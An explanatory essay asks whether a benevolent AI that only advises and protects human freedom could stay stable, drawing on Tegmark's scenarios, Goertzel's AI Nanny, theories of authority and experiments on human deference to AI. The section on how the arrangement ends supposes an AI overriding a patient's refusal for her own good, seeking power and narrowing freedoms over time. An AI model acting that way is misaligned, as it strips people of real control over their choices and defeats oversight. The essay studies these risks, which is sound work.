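# Could a benevolent AI that leaves humans free remain a stable arrangement?

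## What the arrangement is and how it could end

A benevolent AI that leaves humans free is one of several proposals for how people could live alongside machines that think better than they do. The AI knows more than the people it serves, predicts and plans better, and wants things to go well for them. Its role is limited to advising them and protecting their freedom to decide for themselves. At least at first, people would benefit from its better judgment without being ruled by it. The harder question is whether the arrangement would last, and whether the AI's good intentions would be enough to sustain it.

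The question has become practical because AI can now take on days of work. In May 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, which is about the limit of what METR's tests can reliably measure. Anyone who hands over two days of work also hands over the small choices within it, and has to decide which ones to keep.

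### Neighbouring proposals

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) asked the public which of them they preferred and who should be in control if superintelligence (AI far beyond human level in all areas) arrives. Five of the futures bear on the arrangement, and the other seven range from a utopia without property to human extinction. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarised all twelve for the Future of Life Institute, the think tank that Tegmark co-founded. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Tegmark's book also discusses, had earlier proposed a related idea, the "AI Nanny". *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposed a temporary guardian to hold off the Singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology and machine intelligence, until people had worked out how to make it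 go well.

| Scenario | Who decides what | What the AI forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | People decide everything except whether to build another superintelligence | A second superintelligence |
| Protector god | People feel in charge of their lives; the AI steers events out of sight | Nothing openly |
| Benevolent dictator | The AI runs society; people choose among ways of life within its rules | Violence, weapons, evading surveillance, rival superintelligences |
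| Enslaved god | The humans who confine the AI | Nothing; its controllers set the limits |
| Libertarian utopia | Each owner, human or machine, over their own property | No single AI makes rules; property law bars taking what others own |
| AI Nanny | The AI controls the world for up to 200 years, within what it expects a strong majority to accept | Technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job |

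The gatekeeper comes nearest to the arrangement examined here. It interferes as little as it can, and people keep every decision but one. The drawback of losing that decision, in Conn's summary, is that robots of slightly less than human intelligence are everywhere and technological progress stalls for good. A gatekeeper also has no duty to advise anybody. The arrangement examined here is roughly a gatekeeper that gives advice, or an adviser with some of a gatekeeper's powers.

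The protector god maximises human happiness and preserves people's *feeling* of control, but it could do both while deciding everything important itself. The enslaved god is close to the opposite case. It is restrained by confinement rather than goodwill, and whether its inventions do good or harm depends on the people who control it. The benevolent dictator has plenty of goodwill but very few limits on its power. Tegmark imagines sectors of the Earth with their own laws, free of disease and poverty, where many residents are still dissatisfied because they have no say in where humanity as a whole is going. The libertarian utopia has no guardian. Humans, cyborgs, uploads (minds copied into computers) and superintelligences live side by side, and only property law protects a person whose home is wanted by a vastly cleverer neighbour.

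Goertzel describes his nanny AI as only mildly superhuman, perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It has access to worldwide surveillance and commands a large force of robots. Its goals include abolishing disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Strong inhibitions keep it from rewriting those goals, raising its own intelligence quickly, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. That last protection is weaker than a vote, because the AI itself works out what the majority would oppose.

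The nanny must also hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admits is arbitrary. People spend that time working out what the successor should be like, but control does not return to them afterwards. In a journal article on the same idea, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, the nanny may even delay the Singularity forever. Goertzel defends the scheme by comparing it to government, which he dislikes but thinks necessary.

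### Advice, protection and authority

A medical example shows how these schemes differ. A patient with an irregular heartbeat has to decide whether to start a blood thinner, which lowers her risk of a stroke but raises her risk of bleeding. A diagnostic system reads her records and recommends the drug. If the system can only inform and recommend, it is an *advisory AI*. If it can also act, and its aim or rules require it to protect her ability to make her own choices, it is a *freedom-protecting AI*. It could then stop a clinic from starting a treatment she never agreed to, or make an insurer show her the options it left out. This requires power over other people, which an advisory AI doesn't need.

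Present-day proposals use both ideas. Keep The Future Human, a policy proposal for AI, recommends that people stay centrally involved in what a system does and not delegate key decisions to it. If a system acts with some autonomy, the proposal would require its builders to guarantee limits on what it can do. They would have to estimate the probability of something happening and give a reason to believe the estimate, much as engineers in other safety-critical fields calculate the mean time between failures.

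The *capability gap* is how much better the system decides than the patient. If she would choose well in 60 out of 100 cases like hers and the system would in 90, the gap is wide, and she will probably want to rely on the system. She may practice *deference*, taking the drug because the system recommends it and adopting its judgment in place of her own, though she can still refuse tomorrow. Or she may choose *delegation*, signing a form that lets the system make the decision itself, such as adjusting her dose every night without asking. An *override* is when she refuses the drug against the recommendation or halts the nightly adjustments. Others can inspect the form or setting that delegation leaves behind, but deference leaves no record, so they can't tell whether a patient weighed the advice and agreed or stopped reading it long ago.

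Economists have a vocabulary for the gap between her right to refuse and whatever actually settles the matter. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. Their model has a boss, who may overrule, and a subordinate, who recommends. Each makes an effort to learn what the available projects are worth. The boss succeeds with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*. A boss who knows the projects picks her favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate knows them, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because choosing blind could land her with something much worse. His favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* is at most 1 and measures how far his choice suits her. Her expected payoff is

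*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)*

where *g(E)* is what it costs her to inform herself. The subordinate has real authority in a share *(1 − E)·e* of cases, and nobody's rights have changed.

Suppose the patient has the boss's role, and she can work out the right treatment herself one time in ten, while the system can nine times in ten. The system's recommendation then settles the 81 cases in every 100 where it can work out the treatment and she can't (0.9 × 0.9), although she could refuse in all of them.

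The formula also shows how much she gains from learning more. Before counting her effort, her gain is *B(1 − eα)* times the increase in *E*. If *e* is 0.9 and the adviser's choices suit her only half as well as her own would (*α* = 0.5), the multiplier is 0.55*B*. With a perfectly well-disposed adviser (*α* = 1), it is only 0.1*B*. Subordinates in the model recommend the wrong project because it brings them perks, a better career or less work. A benevolent AI has none of these motives, so the patient has less reason to inform herself than a boss with a selfish subordinate does. The model leaves out any value she places on making the choice herself, and that value is a large part of why anyone would want the arrangement.

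Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that move real authority downwards while formal authority stays where it is. Most emergency wards face two of them, overload and urgency, on any given night.

### What "stable" means

An arrangement is *stable* if it persists under ordinary pressures or returns after a disturbance. Ordinary pressures can arise without ill will from anyone, and include tired staff, tight budgets, a competitor's lower price, and repeated good experiences of following the AI's advice. As an example of a disturbance, doctors might let a diagnostic system decide alone during an epidemic. If they take the decisions back afterward, the arrangement has returned. If they never do, it was unstable, even if it had worked well before.

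A stable arrangement is not necessarily a good one. In "1984", another of Tegmark's futures, a human-led surveillance state permanently blocks research towards superintelligence, and that arrangement could be very stable. A planned ending does not make an arrangement unstable. If Goertzel's AI nanny hands over control on schedule, it has worked as he intended.

The arrangement lasts only as long as people have real authority. If every patient in a country keeps the right to refuse treatment but none can still judge when to use it, the arrangement has ended, even though no law has changed. An unused right is still worth having when the system goes badly wrong, but only if somebody can recognise that it has.

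Vitalik Buterin, a developer of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts that any such arrangement would last. According to the news site ForkLog, he said that many science-fiction series show superintelligent AI submitting to humans, and called this extremely unstable. The arrangement could end in three ways.

### Three ways it can end

**People stop deciding.** Without anyone breaking a rule, patients defer to the AI more often, then delegate the decisions they were already deferring on, and after some years they only sign off on what it decides. Across a whole society, this becomes what researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces people in many separate roles, without any seizure of power. The essay *On visions of a good future for humanity* includes a path on which people at first freely give up some control, but the loss suddenly becomes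 permanent and coercive.

**Rivals without the same limits displace it.** A hospital whose AI waits for each patient's consent treats fewer people than one whose AI treats them without waiting, and a country that limits its AI to giving advice may fear a neighbour that doesn't. Goertzel made the same point about giving up technology altogether. He expected that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would take advantage of this rather than follow its example. *On visions of a good future for humanity* describes the pressure on any company head or politician in a position to launch a superintelligence, who may well think "as long as it's not Google" or "as long as it's not China".

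The gatekeeper and the nanny both prevent this ending by forbidding rival AIs. But enforcing that ban means watching for rivals and stopping them, which an AI cannot do through advice alone. Goertzel accepts that installing his nanny would require either one party to act without everyone else's permission or the most powerful governments to cooperate more than they do today. An arrangement that protects itself against competitors in this way is somewhat closer to rule by the AI.

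**The AI stops keeping to its limits.** An AI can break its limits without changing its goals. If the patient is about to refuse the blood thinner and the AI expects her to have a stroke by spring, its concern for her is a reason to stop her. Goertzel thinks the usual fear, that power will corrupt the AI, is confused. He argues that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no reason to swap them for selfish ones. He is probably right that power alone wouldn't explain an AI becoming selfish.

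The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power whatever their purpose. Goertzel answers that this applies to an AI competing with rough equals, and his proposed AI nanny would have none. That does not seem to solve the problem, because, as *On visions of a good future for humanity* argues, controlling its surroundings makes almost any goal easier for an agent to reach, whether the goal is curing disease or conquest. An AI might at first leave people free in the areas that matter least to it, and narrow those areas later.

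Goertzel concedes that his nanny might misread its goals, and might even misread its instruction to stay open-minded about misreading them. He would want people to gain experience with it before giving it much power. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports a more pessimistic view from the AI safety researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They think programming a safe nanny requires first solving most, if not all, of the problems in building a fully "Friendly" AI, one whose goals stay good for humans even as it improves itself. Goertzel proposed the nanny because he thought it would be much easier to build, but if Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, giving it only modest powers would save its builders little work.

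### An objection that does not depend on time

Some critics would reject the arrangement even if it never ended. They think freedom requires non-domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. By that standard, the patient is not free while the system could overrule her, however reliably it holds back. Nor are the people in the protector god scenario, even though they feel in command of their lives and many of them doubt that the AI exists. Showing that the arrangement is stable would not answer these critics, because if they are right, stability only keeps people unfree for longer.

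## Why deferring to a better decider is reasonable each time

A patient who thinks hard about every recommendation can still follow nearly all of them, for good reasons. Suppose the patient with the irregular heartbeat and her diagnostic system each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether she should start the blood thinner. She gets questions like this right with probability *p*, and the system does with probability *q*. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so she is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the system is.

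They can disagree in two ways. Either the system is right and she is wrong, which has probability *q(1 − p)*, or she is right and the system is wrong, which has probability *p(1 − q)*. When they disagree, then, the system is right with probability

*q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]*

If a person is right 75% of the time and the system 95%, they disagree in 27.5% of cases, and the system is right in about 86% of those. If the system improves to 99%, it is right in about 97% of the disagreements.

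She would be right in 95% of all cases if she always followed the system, but in only 85% if she settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, as she might if she felt that she ought to win some of the arguments.

### When an override pays

Those figures are averages, and she may know more than usual about a particular case. Call her chance of being right in that case *p′*. Overriding the system is worthwhile if *p′(1 − q)* is greater than *q(1 − p′)*. The *p′q* terms cancel, leaving *p′ > q*, so she has to be more reliable on this question than the system is.

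Feeling certain is not enough reason for her to override the system. Suppose she is right 90% of the time when she feels certain, which is a good record for a person. If the system is right 99% of the time, eleven out of twelve of her confident overrides would be mistakes.

She could still have the advantage in some cases, such as when she knows something the system doesn't. Perhaps she fell twice last month and told nobody, so the system's records are incomplete and it is less likely than usual to be right. But she can tell the system about the falls, and then she no longer has that advantage. Private facts therefore justify an override mainly when she can't or won't share them.

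It is harder for her to defer about her own wishes. She may dread a bleed more than a stroke because she nursed her father through a bleed. A system that has watched her choices for years might predict such preferences well, and perhaps predict what she will want in ten years better than she can. It would have more trouble judging what she wants now better than she does.

Questions of value are different again, because the model assumes that a right answer exists before anyone chooses. If she asks how much risk of bleeding is worth accepting for a lower risk of stroke, there may be no fact to score the system against, and then *q* has no meaning. But real recommendations mix medicine with values. "Take the drug" depends on some weighting of strokes against bleeds, and a patient who defers on the medicine usually accepts that weighting too.

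The errors do not have to be independent for the system to be right in most disagreements. Let *c* be the share of cases in which both are wrong. The system alone is right in *(1 − p) − c* of cases, and she alone is right in *(1 − q) − c*. The first share is larger whenever *q* is larger than *p*, whatever *c* is. With *p* at 75% and *q* at 95%, the system is right in 83% of disagreements if the two never err together, and in all of them if she errs every time it does.

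The true figure is probably higher than the 86% we get by assuming independence, since a confusing case tends to confuse everyone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that on questions where an AI had low confidence, it got 37.7% right, while people working alone got 28.4%. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that an AI may contribute little independent information, which makes agreeing with it less reassuring.

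Independence matters much more for second opinions. If three people, each right 75% of the time and erring independently, all disagree with a system that is right 95% of the time, there is about a 59% chance that they are right. If the system is right 99% of the time, it takes five such people to outweigh it. So a group can have good reason to override the system even when no member would alone. But three doctors don't give independent opinions if they trained at the same hospital and read the system's recommendation before forming a view.

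### Whether people still add accuracy

A person who is less accurate than an AI overall could still improve the result by catching the AI's errors. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. They reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations; 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

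People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The losses came in tasks where people chose among fixed options (−0.27). Tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, showed an average gain of 0.19, though the true effect could be zero.

The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (effect size 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (effect size −0.54). A human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied.

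One experiment shows the contrast neatly. Participants used the same interface, and the AI was right 73% of the time on both of two tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people's errors and the AI's were independent, someone who always knew whether to trust their own judgment or the AI's would have scored about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. Participants came close to this on the birds but fell far short on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, people can no longer choose well between their own judgment and the AI's at about the point where the AI becomes better than them at the task.

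The results varied greatly between experiments, and laboratory tasks may not resemble work in a hospital. The AI systems are also old by now, but better AI would be expected to move tasks from the group where people help into the group where they hurt, so the systems' age does little to weaken the accuracy argument. That argument counts against letting people have the last word, but not against giving them advice, which helped them a great deal.

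In newer experiments, people still improve on AI alone, but not by much. In the work by Xu and colleagues, AI alone scored 68.9%, and combining its answers with human ones raised that to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items. Sending exactly those items to people would have brought the score to about 78%, but the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence couldn't be used to identify them. On the questions the AI was unsure about, seeing its suggestions raised people's accuracy to 38.3%, just above the AI's own. They gained mainly by adopting correct suggestions, and much less by overriding wrong ones.

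Better signals of doubt do seem to help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This is measured by AUC, the chance that an AI is more confident in a correct answer than in an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For every 0.1 of AUC, the human-AI team gained about two percentage points relative to its better member. But these AIs left about a third of their answers for people to correct, while an AI that is right 99% of the time leaves only one in a hundred.

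*Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours a different procedure, in which people and the AI judge separately and a rule combines their answers. This keeps their judgments independent, but the rule then determines the final decision. If there is one person and one AI, the AI is more accurate, and there is nothing else to go on, the best rule is always to follow the AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that where AI is already better than people at decisions that can be scored, people have repeatedly lowered accuracy unless the collaboration was designed to prevent it. That conclusion relies heavily on the same 106 experiments, so it adds little independent confirmation.

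### Approving what one cannot check

The uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model is in much the same position as the patient. She approves what her subordinate recommends because some of the other projects would harm her and she can't tell which.

Aghion and Tirole point out that a boss's right to refuse can be useful even when she is uninformed. If her subordinate wouldn't mind one of the harmful projects and can prove which one it is, she can refuse to sign anything until he has ruled it out. A patient could likewise refuse the blood thinner until the system shows her, on a list her pharmacist can check, that it doesn't clash with her other medicines.

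This works only with what the economists call *hard* information, which the other party can verify without effort. *Soft* information is a suggestion that she can accept or reject. As the capability gap widens, more of the system's reasons are likely to be soft for her, because she can't follow them well enough to verify them.

In the same model, a boss loses less by delegating to a subordinate whose choices suit her. Uncomfortably, this means that trusting a benevolent AI is a reason to hand over the decision itself. The boss has most reason to keep the decisions she knows well from experience, but the better the AI is, the fewer of those decisions her knowledge can improve.

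### Expertise and the right to decide

Being right more often makes the system wise to follow, but whether it also gives the system a claim to obedience is a question for political philosophy. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the *service conception*, is that authority has to serve the people under it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes the usual way to show that someone has authority over you, which is to show that you would act better on the reasons you already have by accepting their directives as binding than by working from those reasons yourself. The directives should rest on those same reasons, and once issued, they replace your own weighing instead of adding to it. The patient with the coin shows why this is less extreme than it sounds, since she was right less often when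 she kept putting her own view first.

On its own, this test would give a benevolent AI with better judgment than ours authority over much of life. Raz adds an *independence condition*, which limits the test to matters where deciding well is more important than deciding for yourself. The AI would have no authority over other matters, however accurate it became. For example, a man should choose his own friends, even though a team of government psychologists might choose better ones for him.

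It is less clear which decisions those are. Placani (2021) argues in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that people may be unable to compare the value of acting on better reasons with the value of deciding for themselves. Some patients would want to decide for themselves whether to take a blood thinner, as they would when choosing a friend, while others would defer to a doctor as they would to a plumber.

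Raz also requires that people be able to know that an authority passes the test. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies this requirement to an AI far more capable than any human institution. People wouldn't need to understand the AI's reasoning, but they would need to judge its track record. That becomes difficult if its actions change the world so much that nobody can say what would have happened without them. The AI could also anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it. In the disagreement model, the patient needs an estimate of *q*, and the system may be her only source for one. Rost's concern applies even if the AI is trying to do its job.

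The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that Raz's test would give authority to people who don't have it. A client might do better by following every instruction from her financial adviser, but she isn't answerable to the adviser if she ignores one. Raz could reply that the adviser only makes conditional recommendations, such as to buy certain bonds if she wants a safe income, and that she may drop that goal. An advisory AI could work on the same terms and would never need to claim authority.

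In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) rejects the inference from expertise to authority, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" It makes sense to defer to a doctor, he writes, but the doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent.

Most people never consented to their government, so political authority needs another basis. Estlund thinks its justification must be acceptable to every *qualified* point of view. This standard excludes people who simply want to dominate others but includes many who are mistaken. Someone who wrongly doubts that the AI knows best could still hold a qualified view, and in that case being right would not give the AI authority over him.

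Estlund compares democracy to a jury. A verdict binds us, within limits, even when it is wrong, because it came from a procedure that tends to get things right. Democracy has to do better than a coin toss, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate method available. An AI would therefore not gain the right to replace a parliament just by making better laws. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund adds that some bosses can justify their authority, but that knowing best is not enough to do so.

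Raz and Estlund disagree about what authority a superior adviser could claim, but neither gives the patient much reason to override its advice about her heart. Estlund's argument supports leaving formal authority with her, but she can accept that argument and still follow the system each time, in which case real authority passes to the system anyway.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, on condition that they received warnings about its limits. Rost reads the ruling as letting the tool inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost thinks judges can maintain that distinction while they can still reach an independent view, but questions whether it could survive a much wider gap in ability between the judges and the tool.

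### How the deferrals add up

If the patient follows the system whenever they disagree, she always ends up with the system's answer. Her own opinion changes nothing, so she has little reason to spend an evening forming one. When she stops forming opinions, her results stay just as good, but she may slowly lose the ability to notice if they get worse.

Small losses can accumulate in the same way. Aghion and Tirole describe *contingent delegation*, in which the subordinate acts without asking and the boss can reverse his decision afterwards at some loss to herself. It makes sense for her to step in only when the decision would harm her more than reversing it would. Suppose the system adjusts the patient's dose every night, a poor setting does her 1 unit of harm, and going to the clinic to reverse it would do her 5. A hundred poor settings do her 100 units of harm, even though she was right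 to leave each one alone. She could cancel the whole arrangement, but then she would lose the good settings too.

Deferring can also make a group less accurate even though it makes every member more accurate. Suppose 25 people vote on a question that has a right answer. Each is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right more than 99% of the time, a result that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Now suppose each voter learns that an AI is right 95% of the time and votes as it advises. The majority is then right only 95% of the time, because whenever the AI is wrong, all 25 voters are wrong together.

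Real voters read the same newspapers and share prejudices, so their errors are far from independent and the majority's advantage is smaller than this, or absent. Rost cites the political theorist Hélène Landemore's argument that groups of people who think differently can outperform individual experts. It is an open question whether such groups could also outperform an AI whose thinking is unlike any human group's.

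Any one person also has little reason to keep deciding for herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar problem about obeying the law: one citizen's obedience makes no discernible difference to whether the state can function. Similarly, a patient who keeps working out her own answers makes no discernible difference to whether her country can still check its medical AI, and she has to do all of that work herself. The philosopher Christopher Wellman answers the problem about law by arguing that fairness requires people who benefit from a joint effort to do their share. Patients might be able to meet a comparable duty with fairly little effort, by forming a view before they see the recommendation, recording it, and following the system anyway.

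Large organisations can lose control like this without AI. Aghion and Tirole note that shareholders have limited control over a company's board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often approve whatever the divisions send up. A health service could lose control the same way with an AI at the bottom of the chain. A doctor approves the AI's treatment plans, the hospital approves the budget that follows from them, and the ministry approves the hospital's budget, each acting sensibly on what they know.

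Estlund's doctor at least had the patient's consent. In this health service, people have agreed to thousands of separate recommendations, but nobody has asked them whether an AI should run the service. Estlund argues that you can't consent to something without realising it. If he is right, people can agree to every recommendation without having consented to an AI running the service.

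## How far people defer in experiments and in use

People can have good reasons to defer without deferring for those reasons. Two patients might both accept every recommendation from a diagnostic system. One has looked at its record and would start refusing if the record got worse, while the other would keep accepting whatever appeared on the screen. Nobody can tell them apart as long as the system works well.

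To tell whether people follow advice out of good sense or habit, an experimenter has to vary the quality of the advice and see whether people follow it less when it gets worse. If the advice is always good, people will follow it in either case.

### When people trusted algorithms too little

A decade ago, researchers were more worried about people ignoring good algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants watched forecasts by a statistical model, a person, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next forecasts or the person's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it forecast better than the person. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

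This aversion would help to keep people making their own decisions. A patient who saw the system make one bad decision might go back to choosing her own treatment. She would probably choose worse, but she would have real authority again. But she has to notice the mistake first, and as the capability gap widens, the system makes fewer mistakes and she gets worse at recognising them.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), however, the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and that the size of the allowed adjustment hardly mattered. This casts doubt on the hope that a right to override will keep people in charge, since even a very small right made participants comfortable relying on the model for nearly everything.

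In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when the alternative to the algorithm's advice was their own estimate. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

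People have traditionally given too little weight to human advice too. If someone's first estimate is 100 and an adviser suggests 160, they typically settle on about 120, a third of the way, although meeting in the middle would usually be more accurate. If people treated AI advice like this, their own judgment would still count for twice as much as the AI's, but recent experiments suggest that they often give AI advice more weight than this.

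### Following advice that is wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School varied the quality of the advice directly. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which a wrong answer tends to come to mind first. In one puzzle from the original test, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and test-takers have to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five.

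Some participants solved puzzles alone, while others could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give correct answers on some puzzles and faulty ones on others. Those with access chose to consult it on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. They followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time.

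Someone who paid no attention to quality would follow correct and faulty advice equally often. The participants did a little better, following correct advice about 13 points more often. Even this difference may exaggerate how carefully they checked, because a participant who solved a puzzle unaided would agree with correct advice and disagree with faulty advice without having examined either.

These two rates also show when such overrides are worth making. Suppose people keep overriding at the same rates, and suppose generously that they find the right answer every time they reject a faulty one. If the chatbot is right with probability *q*, their accuracy is

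*0.927q + 0.202(1 − q)*

People who always followed the chatbot would be exactly as accurate as it is, so overriding it helps only if it is right less than about 73% of the time. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, people who override this way would score at most 89%. They can spot some errors, but with a chatbot this accurate they would lose more by rejecting correct answers than they would gain by catching wrong ones.

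The participants' behaviour might have been reasonable with an AI that is usually right, but it served them badly with this faulty chatbot. A harder question is whether people would change their behaviour after learning that the chatbot was unreliable. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle how they had done, but the faulty chatbot still made them less accurate. It also did so in the second experiment, when participants were under time pressure.

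Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, adopting the AI's answer as one's own with very little scrutiny. They distinguish it from *offloading*, as when someone uses a calculator for a sum but keeps control of the reasoning around it. Participants surrendered more often if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less, or scored lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Consulting the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer.

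The puzzles are designed to catch people who don't stop to think, so they may exaggerate how readily people defer in other settings. A patient deciding on treatment for her own heart would probably think harder. Still, this is the clearest recent test of whether people notice bad advice, because the same people received both good and bad advice from the same source.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied an earlier step, when people decide whether they know enough to answer at all. Across five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film. Participants could decline to answer any question. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, because a language model was likely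 to invent answers about them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time people declined 44% without AI and 3% with it.

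Three more experiments put money at stake. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither earned nor lost anything by declining. In the version that reminded them of this before every question, the results were as follows, with wrong answers calculated by subtraction:

| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
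| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Under these payment rules, answering makes sense only for participants who think they are more likely to be right than wrong. Anyone could avoid a loss by typing "I don't know" for all six questions. The average participant without AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions, and the average participant with AI would lose about 36 cents.

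When no money was at stake, participants who had the AI gave fewer right answers in total than those who didn't, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. In the one experiment that measured confidence, having the AI raised it from about 30 to 76 on a scale of 100, again with no money at stake.

When money was at stake, people were more careful. They asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, got more answers right and declined to answer somewhat more often. Money raised the share of declined answers by similar amounts with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted a smaller effect when AI was available. They conclude that AI affects people's willingness to use their own judgment more than their capacity to use it. If so, higher stakes might lead people to use their own judgment more, though the researchers tested only small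 sums.

In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. Without money at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% when they had no AI. Never asking an AI for advice would therefore not protect someone whose software displays the AI's answers anyway.

All the advice in these experiments was meant to be bad, so they can't show whether people would have followed good advice more. Participants also had little reason to expect such a poor adviser. The researchers tried several stronger models, including GPT-5.5, which often answered every question correctly except the hardest. Someone used to such models might reasonably have expected help with a film question. The experiments do show that people carried their trust over to an AI that gave bad advice.

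A language model's reluctance to admit ignorance may be partly responsible. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people may adopt this reluctance when they let the model judge for them. An adviser that admitted when it didn't know might make people more willing to do the same, but these experiments didn't include one.

### Choices with two sound answers

Many professional decisions, unlike trivia and puzzles, have no right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial that tested whether experts still make the decisions that matter when they hand work to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps. People commonly assume that they do, and that the agent just writes the code and runs the numbers.

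The company recruited 61 analysts experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. Fifty of them used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and eleven chose to work without AI. The analysts evaluated a programme that advised farms in a fictional cooperative, and recommended whether to expand or end it.

The work involved four methodological decisions, each with two defensible options, several of which Turner (2026) gives in *AI advice and expert judgment*. Analysts could measure success by crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs. They could compare farms by adjusting for differences in their levels, or by difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time. They also had to decide whether to assess the cooperative's whole membership or only the farms enrolled in the programme, and how to weight the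 data.

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent argued for its option as well as it honestly could, but had instructions to give way if the evidence went against that option.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, their paper on the trial, that the analysts took the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have matched its preference about half the time by chance. If the agent's preference settled a share *d* of the decisions and the rest split evenly between the two options, then *d + (1 − d)/2 = 0.86*, so *d* = 0.72. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the agent had real authority over nearly three quarters of the decisions, although the analysts had formal authority over all of them.

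The Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel reported in *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* that the analysts followed the agent most often on how to measure success (92%) and least often, though still far above chance, on which farms to include (81%).

Some analysts stated a view before they heard the agent's case. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option and in only 6% when it agreed with them, according to *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, an account of the trial by the Romanian news agency Mediafax. Forming an opinion first thus gave the analysts only limited protection, though it had seemed an easy way for the patient to keep using her own judgment.

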